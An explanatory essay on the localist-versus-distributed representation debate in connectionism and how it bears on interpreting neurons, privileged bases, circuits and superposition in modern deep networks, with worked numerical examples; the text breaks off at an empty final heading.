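# Localist and distributed representation, and what the debate implies for interpreting features in deep networks

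## What did localist and distributed theorists disagree about?

Localist and distributed representation are two ways a neural network can encode things such as letters, words or faces. In a localist code, each thing has its own unit, which becomes active when that thing is present. In a distributed code, each thing is a pattern of activity over several units, and every unit takes part in the patterns for several things. Psychologists and computer scientists have argued over the two since the 1980s as part of connectionism, the attempt to explain thought with networks of simple, neuron-like elements. They disagreed about models of reading and memory and also about the brain, where the localist position is known by the term "grandmother cell", meaning a neuron that stands for one particular person.

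Researchers studying what large artificial neural networks compute now face a related question. They can look for meaning in single neurons, or train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to find combinations of neurons that each seem to represent one thing. Whether such combinations revive localism depends on how localism is defined, and its supporters and critics did not all define it the same way.

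### A three-unit example

A unit, or neuron, is one element of a network layer, and its activation for a given input is a single number. The activations of all the units in a layer form its activation vector, which we can treat as a point in a space with one axis per unit. A direction in this space is a weighted combination of units. The readout along a direction is the sum of each activation multiplied by its unit's weight. For activations (a₁, a₂, a₃) and weights (w₁, w₂, w₃), the readout is w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃. A unit in the next layer computes a similar weighted sum over its incoming connections, usually followed by a threshold or another nonlinear step.

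Suppose the layer has to encode the words *be*, *by* and *ye*.

| Word | Dedicated units | Overlapping patterns | Weights that read the word out of the overlapping patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| *be* | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (½, ½, −½) |
| *by* | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) | (½, −½, ½) |
| *ye* | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 1) | (−½, ½, ½) |

With dedicated units, activity in the first unit is enough to identify the word as *be*. In the overlapping code, the first unit is active for both *be* and *by*, so identifying the word requires checking the other units too. The layer holds the same information in both codes, since each set of weights in the last column gives 1 for its own word and 0 for the other two.

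The two codes respond differently to damage and learning, though. If the first unit is deleted, the dedicated code loses *be* altogether, while the overlapping patterns shrink to (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), which still differ from one another. Now suppose the network learns a new fact about *be* by strengthening the connections from the active units to some output until that output reaches 1. With dedicated units, the other words have no effect on the output. With overlapping patterns, the two active units supply ½ each, so *by* and *ye*, which each share a unit with *be*, also drive the output to ½.

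### Four definitions

*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) gave the definitions that much of the later debate starts from. A local representation uses "one computing element for each entity". In a distributed representation, a pattern of activity over many elements represents each entity, and each element takes part in representing many entities.

Their main reason for preferring the second was the spillover just described. If you learn that chimpanzees like onions, you will probably think it more likely that gorillas do. A network with overlapping patterns for chimpanzee and gorilla makes this generalization automatically, because learning about one ape changes connections that the other's pattern also uses. If the network then learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, the connections from the part of the pattern shared by all apes weaken, and the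 fact stays tied to the part specific to chimpanzees. Hinton and colleagues acknowledged that the same spillover is interference when the items are unrelated. Giving the items perpendicular patterns (dedicated units are the simplest case) prevents the interference, but it also prevents the automatic generalization.

The computer scientist Jerome Feldman argued for compact codes in the same year. His *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge* (Feldman, 1986) rejected both the "punctate" extreme, in which each concept has a single neuron, and the "holographic" extreme, in which every unit in the system takes part in coding every concept.

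The punctate scheme would need more neurons than the brain has. A visual system that distinguishes ten values of each of six local properties, such as orientation, hue and depth, would need 10⁶ units to cover all the combinations at one point of the image. With about 10⁶ points, it would need 10¹² units, ten times Feldman's figure for the whole brain. Overlap solves this problem. If each point has six groups of units, and each group resolves a different property into ten values and the other five into only two, then a group needs 10 × 2⁵ = 320 units. The six groups need 1,920 units per point, compared with a million in the punctate scheme.

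Overlap also causes interference, which Feldman called cross-talk. When two objects appear at the same spot, the units can signal "ghosts", such as the size of one object combined with the orientation of the other. The problem is worst in a holographic code, because the patterns for any two concepts interfere with each other. Spreading a concept over many units also requires more wiring. Linking a concept spread over N units to M other concepts takes M × N connections, but a single intermediate unit reduces that to N + M. Feldman concluded that between 3 and 100 units represent each concept, and that these groups of units overlap.

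That answer fits the 1986 definition of a distributed representation, in which several units represent each concept and each unit helps represent several concepts. Feldman complained that people used "distributed representation" for everything from a full hologram to a pair of units, so the term had lost its usefulness. He thought the remaining difference between the camps was largely one of research strategy.

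Feldman also rejected an argument that matters a good deal for learned features, that the two codes are the same thing on different axes. The argument rests on the fact that the weights in the table turn the overlapping code into the dedicated one. Measuring the layer along those three directions gives (1, 0, 0) for *be*, for example. Feldman gave three reasons against it. First, the linear algebra fails because each unit's output has a threshold. Second, a single change of axes works only if the patterns are independent, which limits their number (three units have no room for a fourth independent word). Third, the two codes have radically different computational properties, which he thought was the most important point. The second reason rules out an exact translation when there are more things than units, but not an approximate one.

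The psychologist Mike Page gave localism its most careful definition in *Connectionist modelling in psychology* (2000), and restated it with small changes in *Localist models are compatible with information measures, sparseness indices, and complementary-learning systems* (2017). A localist model must contain localist representations, but it may contain distributed ones as well. The definition applies to a particular type of entity, such as words. A model is localist for words if every familiar word has at least one unit that responds maximally to it. Several units may represent the same word, so that losing one of them doesn't lose the word, and a unit may also respond less strongly to similar words. Page wanted the definition to be all-or-nothing, so that no model could be "semi-localist".

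Jeffrey Bowers, another psychologist on the localist side, made a stronger claim about single units. He wrote in a 2009 article that a unit codes for one familiar thing, "does not directly contribute to the representation of anything else", and has an output that one can interpret on its own. *An extension of the localist representation theory* (Roy, 2013) quotes the sentence.

These definitions can classify the same network differently. For example, a network might represent *be* as (1, ½, 0), *by* as (0, 1, ½) and *ye* as (½, 0, 1). It recognizes a word when that word's own unit passes 0.8, and it computes the pronunciation from a weighted sum of all three units. The code is localist by Page's definition, because every word has a unit that responds maximally to it. It is distributed by Hinton and colleagues' definition, because each word is a pattern over two units and each unit helps represent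 two words. On a natural reading, it also fails Bowers's condition, because the unit for *be* helps produce the pronunciation of *ye*.

The opposite case is a network in which one unit codes only for *be* and overlapping patterns represent all other words. That unit meets all of Bowers's criteria, but the network is still not localist for words in Page's sense. Finding a few such units in a large network therefore does not show how the network encodes everything else.

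### Localist for which things?

If the first unit of the overlapping code in the table detects the letter *b*, the second *e* and the third *y*, then the layer has one dedicated unit per letter. This makes it a localist code for letters, though it is still a distributed code for words.

*Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, Plaut and McClelland's 2010 reply to Bowers, illustrated this point with the interactive activation model of reading. The model has one layer of units for the strokes of letters, one with a unit for each letter at each position, and one with a unit for each word. The word layer is localist for words, while the letter layer is localist for letters and distributed for words. People usually call the whole model localist, but calling any code localist is incomplete without saying what it is localist for. Even textbook distributed networks have something localist in them.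 In the scheme that Hinton and colleagues sketched for "chimpanzees like onions", one group of units represents the agent and another the patient, so each role has its own group, while the item that fills the role is a pattern of activity across that group.

The same model recognizes letters better inside pronounceable non-words than alone, because the units for similarly spelled words support those letters. James Anderson and Hinton described this as a distributed representation of the non-words at the word level. Feldman replied that this was literally untrue, because the model stores nothing about a non-word's length or pronunciation, and nobody would expect it to recognize the same non-word a second time. He thought a general property of such networks explained the benefit, with no need to postulate extra concepts. His objection is a fair warning, because an observer can match almost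 any set of active units to something, and that match alone does not make the set a representation.

Plaut and McClelland thought localism failed over the question of which experiences count as experiences of the same thing. A person's grandmother is an easy case. A slice of toast that Bowers ate one morning is harder, because he encountered it only once and must have recognized it from his experience of other slices. If a single unit represents toast in general, it doesn't distinguish between slices, even though their differences sometimes matter. If each slice has its own unit, recognizing a new slice depends on many units together, and they argued that such a theory is no longer localist.

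Bowers answered in *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells* that localist theory covers only familiar categories. McClelland needs a unit for a particular tulip on his table only if he can tell it from other tulips. Otherwise, a general tulip unit identifies it when the unit's activation passes a threshold, and active units at lower levels may account for how it looks. This answers the objection that there are too few neurons to have one for every experience. But it also means that a pattern over many units represents how this tulip looks, so the localist claim is limited to identification.

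Even Bowers's allies disagreed about what counts as a grandmother cell. Roy includes a neuron that responds to any house or any animal, but Max Coltheart, commenting under Bowers's post, held that a cell for a category is by definition not a grandmother cell.

### Activity and knowledge

The second confusion concerns the word "represent". Bowers had written that a neuron may well respond to more than one thing, and that what matters is whether it codes for more than one. Plaut and McClelland objected that he never defined "codes for". They suggested that his claims make better sense as claims about where a network's knowledge is, whereas the usual definitions of localist and distributed codes are about activity. Activity evoked by a stimulus ends when the stimulus is gone. The network's knowledge lies in the strengths of its connections, which determine the activity that the next stimulus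 will evoke.

The reading model shows that localized knowledge can produce spread-out activity. When the input is *blur*, the unit for *blur* becomes strongly active and the unit for *blue* partly active, so there is a pattern of activity across the word layer. But the knowledge that *time* is a word lies only in the connections between one word unit and its letters. Without that unit, the model can no longer recognize *time* as a word. Hinton and colleagues had already conceded in 1986 that a local code in which activation spreads to related units is hard to tell apart from a distributed one. The main difference they could identify was that the local code has one unit that serves as a "handle", to which it is easy to attach something arbitrary such as a name.

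Recordings of neural activity are limited evidence about whether a code is localist or distributed. Abbott, Rolls and Tovee recorded from 14 face-responsive neurons in monkeys. They could tell apart about ten faces using two or three cells, and about a hundred at the same accuracy using 11 to 13. They took this steep growth as proof that the code was "truly distributed". Page objected that a localist code would show the same growth. A cell dedicated to his great-aunt would respond fairly strongly to his grandmother, who looked like her, and hardly at all to the wrestler Giant Haystacks. The cell's activity would therefore carry information about faces other than the one it stands for, and adding more such cells would add more information. He reproduced the pattern of results in a simulated localist network, using 110 face photographs, each described by 50 numbers.

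Plaut and McClelland argued, conversely, that a unit's narrow responses do not establish that knowledge is localized. In an artificial network, an investigator can at least go beyond recording responses by inspecting the connections, or by deleting the unit and seeing what the network can no longer do.

### Complaints about the vocabulary

Some participants blamed the terms for the misunderstandings. Spratling (2004), in *Local versus distributed*, a late commentary on Page's manifesto, called them a poor taxonomy of neural coding strategies because they invite misinterpretation and describe the strategies badly. Spratling and Johnson (2004), in *Neural Coding Strategies and Mechanisms of Competition*, argued that the two schemes are not a dichotomy because they rest on the same mechanism, in which a neuron responds to certain specific patterns in its input. They also argued that the same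 population of neurons should be able to learn both kinds of representation, depending on the task.

The criticism applies to anyone who classifies whole networks or whole brains as either localist or distributed. It is weaker against a claim that specifies what is encoded and whether the claim concerns activity or connections. For example, "This layer has a dedicated unit for every familiar word" can be true or false regardless of what the neurons have in common.

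Three of the old arguments carry over to deep networks. The argument from selectivity is that we can infer what a unit represents from how exclusively it responds. Bowers accepted this inference, while Plaut and McClelland rejected it for the same recordings. The argument from interference is that overlapping patterns corrupt one another, both when several are active at once and when new learning overwrites old. The extreme form of this overwriting is called catastrophic interference. The argument from interpretability is that localist processing can be transparent, while theory normally cannot explain distributed codes. Cook (2000) made this argument in *Localist representations and theoretical clarity*, but Hinton and colleagues had warned that even the builder of a local network often has only an illusory understanding of it.

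## When do a network's individual units have a special status?

The readout weights for *be*, *by* and *ye* turn an overlapping code into a dedicated one. If no set of axes were special in a network, we could call its code localist or distributed just by choosing which axes to measure it along. To claim that single units carry meaning, we therefore have to assume that the unit axes differ from rotated axes.

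Axes form a privileged basis when the network's architecture or training treats them differently from rotated axes. This makes features more likely to line up with the privileged axes. A feature here is a property that a network represents, and researchers usually assume it corresponds to a direction.

### Smolensky's change of coordinates

The connectionist Paul Smolensky worked out when the choice of axes matters. His paper *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988) describes networks at two levels. The variables are the activities of single units at the lower level and the strengths of whole patterns that stand for concepts at the higher level. In a purely linear network, each unit's activity is exactly a weighted sum of the activities feeding into it. Smolensky wrote that the two levels of such a network are "isomorphic", meaning that both obey laws of the same form. For the details,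 he referred readers to his chapter "Neural and Conceptual Interpretation of PDP Models" in *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986).

We can see why by changing coordinates. Let u be the activation vector and W the matrix of connection weights, so that one step of processing is u′ = Wu. Choose as many independent patterns as there are units, and make them the columns of a matrix P. Every state is then a blend of these patterns, u = Pc, where c lists the strength of each one. Substituting gives

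c′ = P⁻¹WPc.

The concept strengths pass activation to one another through the weights P⁻¹WP, just as the units do through W. In the three-word example, the columns of P are the overlapping patterns, and the rows of P⁻¹ are the readout weights in the earlier table. The way the network runs gives no reason to prefer either description.

But linear networks can't compute much, because a stack of linear layers is equivalent to a single linear layer. Most useful networks are what Smolensky called quasilinear, meaning that each unit passes its weighted sum through a nonlinear function f. Processing becomes u′ = f(Wu), with f acting on each unit separately, and the same substitution gives c′ = P⁻¹f(WPc). In general this differs from f(P⁻¹WPc), so a concept's new strength depends on what f did to every unit that its pattern shares with other patterns, and is no longer a function of the concept's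 own weighted sum.

Smolensky thought the higher-level description still held approximately, since units combine their inputs linearly and learning generally adjusts only the linear weights. In his theory, a localist model, with one unit per concept, could therefore approximately describe a distributed network, with each of the model's units standing for a pattern in the network. Feldman had used the same fact about thresholds to reject the equivalence.

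Another of Smolensky's examples poses a problem for the change of coordinates, even without a nonlinearity. Subtracting the pattern for a cup without coffee from the pattern for a cup with coffee leaves a pattern that represents coffee, but it includes details such as a brown liquid with curved sides touching porcelain. Starting from a can of coffee, or a man with coffee, leaves a different pattern. Smolensky described the various coffee patterns as having a family resemblance. If a concept's pattern changes with context in this way, no single column of P can represent the concept.

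### What a ReLU does to a rotated code

The ReLU, a common nonlinear function in deep networks, replaces negative activations with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Rotating a code can change which activations the ReLU sets to zero, so the choice of axes can matter a lot.

Suppose a layer of two units gives each feature its own unit, representing feature A as (1, 0) and feature B as (0, 1). Rotating both codes by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), where 0.71 is 1/√2, rounded. A linear readout can recover the features from either version. For the rotated codes, the weights (0.71, 0.71) return 1 for A and 0 for B, and the weights (−0.71, 0.71) do the reverse.

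| Features present | Dedicated code | Dedicated code after ReLU | Rotated code | Rotated code after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| B | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) | (0, 0.71) |
| A and B | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) | (0, 1.41) |

The ReLU leaves the dedicated codes unchanged but clips the rotated code for B, so the two rotated codes are 45 degrees apart instead of 90. If only B is present, the old readout weights return ½ for both A and B.

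Changing the readout weights can correct some of the errors caused by clipping. For example, the weights (1.41, 0) return 1 for A alone and 0 for B alone. But they also return 0 when both features are present, because the blend (0, 1.41) is twice the clipped code for B. No linear readout can indicate that A is absent from the clipped code for B and present in the blend.

Adding a large enough constant to the first unit prevents the clipping, because the unit's activation then never falls below zero. The ReLU leaves these inputs unchanged, and the layer behaves like a linear one. If the layer must be nonlinear and also keep A and B separate, there is a reason to align them with the unit axes. A ReLU has the same effect if the units are reordered or scaled by positive factors, but not under other changes of axes.

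Deleting a unit also gives the unit axes a special status, even in a linear network. Deleting the first unit removes A from the dedicated code but leaves B intact. In the rotated code, it turns both A and B into (0, 0.71), so later layers cannot distinguish them.

### Privileged axes in a transformer

In a modern language model, some vectors have special axes and others have arbitrary ones. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) identifies which are which in the transformer, the architecture behind most such models.

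A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and maintains a vector for each token called the residual stream. Two kinds of block take turns reading from the stream and adding their results to it. Attention blocks move information between tokens. MLP blocks (the letters stand for multilayer perceptron) work on one token at a time, in two steps:

h = f(W_in x)

m = W_out h

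Here x is the residual stream, f is a nonlinear function that acts on each unit separately, h is the vector of MLP activations, and m is the MLP output, which the block adds to the stream. People who talk about a language model's neurons usually mean the entries of h.

The architecture gives the residual stream no privileged basis, because we can rotate the stream without changing what the model does. Let R be a rotation matrix, so that RᵀR is the identity. Suppose we replace every stream vector x with Rx, every output matrix W_out with RW_out, and every input matrix W_in with W_inRᵀ. An MLP block now computes W_inRᵀRx, which equals W_inx, so its units receive the same input as before. If we transform the attention blocks, the token embeddings and the final readout in the same way, the model makes the same predictions, although the numbers in its residual stream are different. The 500th number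 in the stream might therefore be high for French text in one of these infinitely many equivalent versions of the model but not in another.

The same is true of the MLP output m, since it's a vector in the residual stream's space. It isn't true of the activations h, because f is applied after the input weights to produce them, and f doesn't commute with rotation. Elhage and colleagues listed MLP activations among the few vectors in a transformer with a privileged basis, along with the tokens and the attention patterns, which record how much each token draws on each of the others. The queries, keys and values, which attention blocks use to compute those patterns and the information they move, have no privileged basis. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it makes little sense to look at the "neurons" of such vectors.

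Transformers complicate this by normalizing the residual stream before each block uses it. Elhage and colleagues showed that most of this step can merge into the neighboring weights. The remaining part divides the whole vector by a single number, so it affects all directions equally.

A privileged basis favors alignment between features and units but doesn't guarantee it. Elhage and colleagues expected MLP neurons to be relatively easy to understand, because the activation function favors alignment and there are typically four times as many neurons as residual stream dimensions. They had little success, except with neurons about 5% of the way through the model, which often responded to groups of short phrases with similar meanings. In a comment added in 2023, Chris Olah, one of the researchers, cited evidence that typical neurons in transformer language models are polysemantic, meaning that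 they respond to several unrelated things. He favored explaining this by superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions and so can't give each one its own axis.

Training, as well as architecture, can create privileged axes. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found that some coordinates of the stream take unusually large values, which shouldn't happen if all axes were equivalent. They traced this mainly to Adam, the algorithm that adjusted the weights during training. Adam scales each weight's step according to the typical size of that weight's own past gradients. If the first gradient for two weights is (1, 0), Adam's first step is proportional to (1, 0). If we rotate the gradient by 45 degrees to (0.71, 0.71), the step becomes proportional to (1, 1), which is about 1.4 times as long. Plain gradient descent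 would take a step of the same length in both cases. Two models that compute the same function can therefore learn differently under Adam if their weights are written in different axes.

These outliers show that training affects the stream's axes differently from rotated ones, but not that each axis has an interpretable meaning.

### Testing the axes by rotating them

The first evidence on whether trained networks use their unit axes came from image classifiers, and the early results conflicted. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy and colleagues (2013) collected the images that most strongly activated a given unit, then did the same for random directions in the same layer. In both cases the images shared some visible property, and the two sets looked equally coherent. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the space as a whole carried the meaning and that individual units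 had no special role.

Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, used images in which people had outlined objects, parts, textures and other concepts. They counted the concepts whose outlines matched the area where some unit was active, then repeated the count as they gradually rotated the layer's axes. Rotation preserves the information in the layer, so a classifier using it can do equally well. But the number of matched concepts fell as the rotation increased, so the units were better aligned with these concepts than random directions were.

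The second test was more demanding because a direction had to respond to a concept in the areas where people had outlined it, across many images, and not elsewhere. In the first test, if a layer places similar images close together, the images furthest along almost any direction will have something in common, and a human viewer will find it. But the second test's count depends on which concepts people had labeled, so it can't show whether rotated axes encode something that nobody had labeled.

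In both tests, researchers rotated the axes of networks that had already finished training. Recent work by George Bird rotates the activation function itself, and lets the network train with the rotated version. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) defines a function for this purpose:

σ(x) = Σᵢ tanh(max(0, x · bᵢ)) bᵢ

The experimenter chooses the directions bᵢ. For each one, the function takes the readout of x along that direction, sets it to zero if it's negative, compresses it with tanh (which levels off at 1), and adds the direction, scaled by the result, to the output.

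If the chosen directions are the two unit axes, the function acts on each unit separately, as a ReLU does. If they are instead the axes rotated by 45 degrees, the codes for A and B become (0.54, 0.54) and (−0.54, 0.54), which are shorter than before but still perpendicular. The dedicated codes (1, 0) and (0, 1) become (0.43, 0.43) and (0, 0.86), which are only 45 degrees apart. The roles of the two codes have reversed, even though the layer has the same two units.

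Bird's follow-up, *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025), reports that trained networks' representations tended to align with the directions that the activation function singles out, and that the alignment moved when those directions moved. The alignment also appeared when the number of directions varied, and it did not depend on the task. Bird argues that such directions are common in deep learning and can also come from normalizers, regularizers and optimizers.

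These experiments have a control that the older ones lacked. In an ordinary network, the unit axes are also the axes of the activation function, so we can't tell whether features align with them because of the units or because of the function. Bird's results suggest that the function is the cause. Individual units have a special status in most networks because most activation functions work on one unit at a time.

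The experiments also make Smolensky's argument more precise. A nonlinearity breaks the symmetry between axes only if its effect depends on direction. Bird proposes isotropic functions, which treat all directions alike. One example would be a function that shortens every vector by an amount that depends only on its length. It is nonlinear, but rotating a vector before or after applying it gives the same result, so it provides no reason to expect features to align with the unit axes. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* presents its adjustable function only as a tool for studying alignment, and doesn't claim that using it would produce a good network.

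### Circuits of neurons in a language model

Alignment between features and units matters for interpretability if it lets researchers explain a large model's behavior with few units. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available language model from Meta with about 459,000 MLP neurons. They looked for circuits, which are small parts of the network that account for a particular behavior. If the model uses its privileged axes, a circuit built from single neurons should be small. If it uses arbitrary axes, each feature spreads over many neurons, and the circuit has to include most of them.

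The behavior was subject-verb agreement, in four types of sentence from an existing benchmark. Example openings, with the correct verb in parentheses, are *The parents* (*are*), *The athlete that the managers* (*like*), *The athlete that the managers like* (*does*) and *The secretaries near the cars* (*have*). Each sentence had a partner in which the relevant noun changed number, such as *The parent* (*is*). The score was the difference between the model's logits (raw scores for possible next tokens) for the correct and incorrect verb forms.

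For every neuron at every token position, the researchers estimated how much the neuron's change in activation between the paired sentences contributed to the score. They did this on 300 pairs per task and kept the neurons with the highest estimates. Then they set all the others to their average activation over the dataset and measured the score on 40 new pairs. Faithfulness, the degree to which the circuit reproduces what the original network does, was

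(circuit's score − score with everything averaged) / (full model's score − score with everything averaged).

For example, if the full model scores 4, the circuit 3.6 and the fully averaged model 0, faithfulness is 0.9. A second measure, completeness, reverses the test by averaging only the circuit. If the circuit contains everything that matters, the model should then score about the same as the fully averaged model, so completeness should be near 0.

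Arora and colleagues first estimated contributions with integrated gradients, which moves a neuron's activation in small steps from its value in one sentence to its value in the other and averages the effect on the score. Circuits made of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP outputs. They hypothesize that this is because only the activations have a privileged basis.

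The comparison changes more than the axes, though, because W_out also compresses 14,336 activations into 4,096 outputs. Features that are separate in the activations may therefore overlap in the outputs, whichever axes are used. Rotating the activations themselves and tracing the circuits again would distinguish the effect of the axes from the effect of compression.

With integrated gradients, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits built from the directions that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) learn. With a different attribution method, RelP, neuron circuits matched SAE circuits in size. RelP freezes each nonlinear operation at its current value, which makes the model linear around one input, and then computes every neuron's contribution in a single backward pass. The researchers used the frozen model only to rank neurons and tested the resulting circuits on the original model.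 Circuits of about 200 neurons had nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Tests on two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 supported the same conclusions.

This parity weakens one argument for learned directions. Part of the SAEs' apparent advantage in earlier comparisons came from a weak baseline. Those comparisons used MLP outputs to represent the neurons, but the coordinates of MLP outputs lie along arbitrary axes. Neurons are also part of the original model, whereas an SAE only approximates a layer's activity. In these tests, the part of the activity that an SAE failed to reconstruct could itself count as part of the circuit.

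The 200 neurons carry the information that varies between sentences, mainly whether a noun is singular or plural. The model may need many other neurons to produce a verb at all. The sentences come from templates, and most of what the model needs to process them is the same in every sentence. Setting a neuron to its average preserves any contribution that stays constant across the dataset. Neuron circuits were again the smallest when the researchers estimated contributions without using the paired sentences, but the sentences still came from the same templates.

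A small circuit also doesn't show that each neuron in it has one meaning. A neuron that responds to plural nouns, chemical formulas and Portuguese would look like a clean detector of grammatical number if it were tested only on sentences about athletes and managers. The connections between neurons were less sparse than the neurons. Starting from the 1,000 neurons with the highest estimates, the best method needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that reasonably comprehensive circuits still contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

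The researchers looked more closely at what individual neurons do in the chat-tuned version of the model, using questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer this, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. The method selected 257 neurons for this question. From these, the researchers picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, which a language model had written, and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". They tested each group by multiplying its activations by a chosen factor, and five of the six groups changed the model's top answer. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for instance, made the model name the capital of another state.

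Changing the activation of just one neuron in the "say a capital" group could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 questions of the same kind. This is good evidence that a single unit can have a large and understandable effect on a model's behavior.

Other neurons in the circuit have less exclusive roles. The "Dallas" group contains two neurons, one described as responding primarily to Houston and the other to various places in Texas. A neuron in the group that leads the model to say *Austin* is described as responding to "words ending in 'un'". If these descriptions are accurate, the model identifies Dallas by a combination of units that also respond to other places. The code for Dallas is then distributed by the 1986 definition, even though it uses few units and lies on privileged axes.

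## Is "distributed" one property or two?

The 1986 definition of a distributed representation requires only overlapping patterns over many units. Very different codes can meet it, and they don't all have the same advantages.

### Thorpe's four codes

In 1989, the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe described four ways binary neurons could represent sixteen colored shapes, one for each combination of four colors and four shapes. Chris Olah used these examples in *Distributed Representations: Composition & Superposition* (2023) to reconsider what people mean by "distributed".

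The local code has one unit for each combination, such as "red triangle". The semi-local code has one unit for each color and one for each shape, so a red triangle activates two units. The highly distributed code has four units, and each of their sixteen on-off patterns stands for one item. The semi-distributed code keeps color and shape separate but represents each color and each shape as a pattern across several units. For example, units A and B together mean green, and D and E together mean square. The table completes this code in one possible way, with three color units (A, B, C) and three shape units (D, E, F). The four patterns in each group are the three possible pairs and all three units together.

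| Code | Units | Active units per item | What a linear readout can select | Can the code hold two items at once? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 16 | 1 | Any set of items | Yes |
| Semi-local | 8 | 2 | Any color, shape or single item, but not every set of items | Partly: the colors and shapes are clear, but not which color goes with which shape |
| Semi-distributed | 6 | 4 to 6 | The same sets as the semi-local code | No: any two colors together activate all three color units, which is also the pattern for a single color |
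| Highly distributed | 4 | 0 to 4 | Any single item, but few larger sets, so most colors and shapes are out of reach | No: the combined pattern always belongs to a single item |

A linear readout selects a set of items if its weighted sum passes a threshold for those items and no others. Suppose a later unit should respond to black circles and white triangles, but not to black triangles or white circles. With the local code, the unit can do this by giving a positive weight to only the two items it needs. No choice of weights works with the semi-local code, because each item's sum is one color weight plus one shape weight. If black circles and white triangles both pass the threshold, the four weights add up to more than twice the threshold. Black triangles and white circles use the same four weights, so at least one of them must pass too.

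The highly distributed code is even more restrictive. Sixteen items have 65,536 possible subsets, and a threshold unit with four on-off inputs can select only 1,882 of them.

But a successful readout doesn't prove that the code has a matching feature. A linear readout can detect red in the local code by adding up the four units for red items. Olah thinks it would be wrong to conclude that this code has a "red" feature, since its units represent only whole items.

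### Composition and superposition

Olah argues that the codes in the table differ in two separate respects, composition and superposition, rather than along a single scale from local to distributed. They can look like a single scale because, from the top of the table to the bottom, the number of units falls and the number active per item tends to rise.

Composition means representing a thing by combining features that also occur in other things. The semi-local code does this, because the unit for red is active for all four red items. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions. The highly distributed code does this by storing sixteen features in four units. Its features are whole items, as in the local code, so a red triangle and a red square need not share any active units. The semi-distributed code does both, because it combines colors with shapes and stores four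 colors in three units.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues had already drawn nearly the same distinction in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). They called the first property decomposability and observed that "distributed representation" has the same ambiguity in deep learning as in neuroscience.

Olah also mentions a third sense that he calls trivial, where a distributed code is a local code with its axes rotated. Every unit may then respond to every item, but the features are still perpendicular and don't outnumber the dimensions.

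The word "superposition" also has an older meaning. Smolensky defined it in 1990 as representing "A and B" by the sum of the patterns for A and B, as Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) recount in *From superposition to sparse codes*. They tested this on an image-recognition network by adding its activation vectors for a picture of an elephant and a picture of a pink ball. The sum resembled the vector for a picture containing both. Across ten such examples, the resemblance was statistically significant for the network's activations but not for the raw pixels. This is evidence that the network combines features by addition, but it doesn't show that the network has more features than dimensions, because perpendicular features also combine by addition.

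### Why the two strategies compete

Olah argues that composition and superposition compete for the same capacity. A layer of m on-off units has 2^m possible states. If n features can occur in any combination, the layer needs a different state for each of the 2^n combinations, so n can be at most m. If the features never occur together, the layer needs only one state per feature, and n can be as large as 2^m.

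In an intermediate case, at most two of the n features occur together. The layer then needs one state for no features, n for single features and n(n − 1)/2 for pairs. Eight binary units have 256 states, so they can store 8 features that combine freely, 22 that occur at most two at a time, or 256 that occur exactly one at a time.

Olah calls combinations that rarely occur "holes" in the space of possible states, which a network can use to store other features. This lets a code combine limited composition with superposition. In the semi-distributed code, an object has only one color, so the code doesn't need to reserve a state for an object that is both red and green.

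These numbers are upper limits, and a later layer may not be able to read the features out. They also apply only to units that are either on or off. A real-valued activation could have unlimited states in principle, so the practical limits come from noise and the kind of readout available.

### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer with two units has to store three features. Their directions can't all be perpendicular, but they can be equally far apart, at 120 degrees:

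w₁ = (1, 0)

w₂ = (−½, √3/2)

w₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

Each direction has length 1, and the dot product of any two is −½. If the features have values x₁, x₂ and x₃, the activation vector is h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃. The readout along the first direction is

w₁ · h = x₁ − ½x₂ − ½x₃.

The last two terms are crosstalk, the false signal that one active feature produces in the readout of another. The three word patterns *be*, *by* and *ye* also overlapped, but they were independent in three dimensions, so suitable weights removed the crosstalk exactly. No weights can do that for three features in two dimensions, although a ReLU can remove the crosstalk some of the time.

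| Features with value 1 | Readouts | After ReLU | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | (1, −½, −½) | (1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| First and second | (½, ½, −1) | (½, ½, 0) | ½ |
| All three | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 3 |

The ReLU recovers a single active feature perfectly. When two features are active, each halves the other's readout. When all three are active, their directions cancel, and none of them can be recovered from the layer.

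Whether sharing is worthwhile depends on how often features occur together. Suppose each feature is independently active with probability p. Exactly two are active with probability 3p²(1 − p), and all three with probability p³. The average squared error is therefore

½ × 3p²(1 − p) + 3 × p³ = 1.5p² + 1.5p³.

The alternative is to give two of the features a dimension each and always guess the average value, p, for the third. This has an average squared error of p(1 − p). Sharing has the lower error when p is below ⅓. Its error is about 65 times lower when features are active 1% of the time (0.00015 compared with 0.0099), but more than twice as high when they are active half the time.

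Sparse features can share dimensions because dropping a feature causes an error every time it occurs, at a rate of about p, while sharing causes an error only when features occur together, at a rate of about p². Without the ReLU, even a feature occurring alone would produce a squared error of ½, and sharing would be worse than dropping a feature.

### How many features fit?

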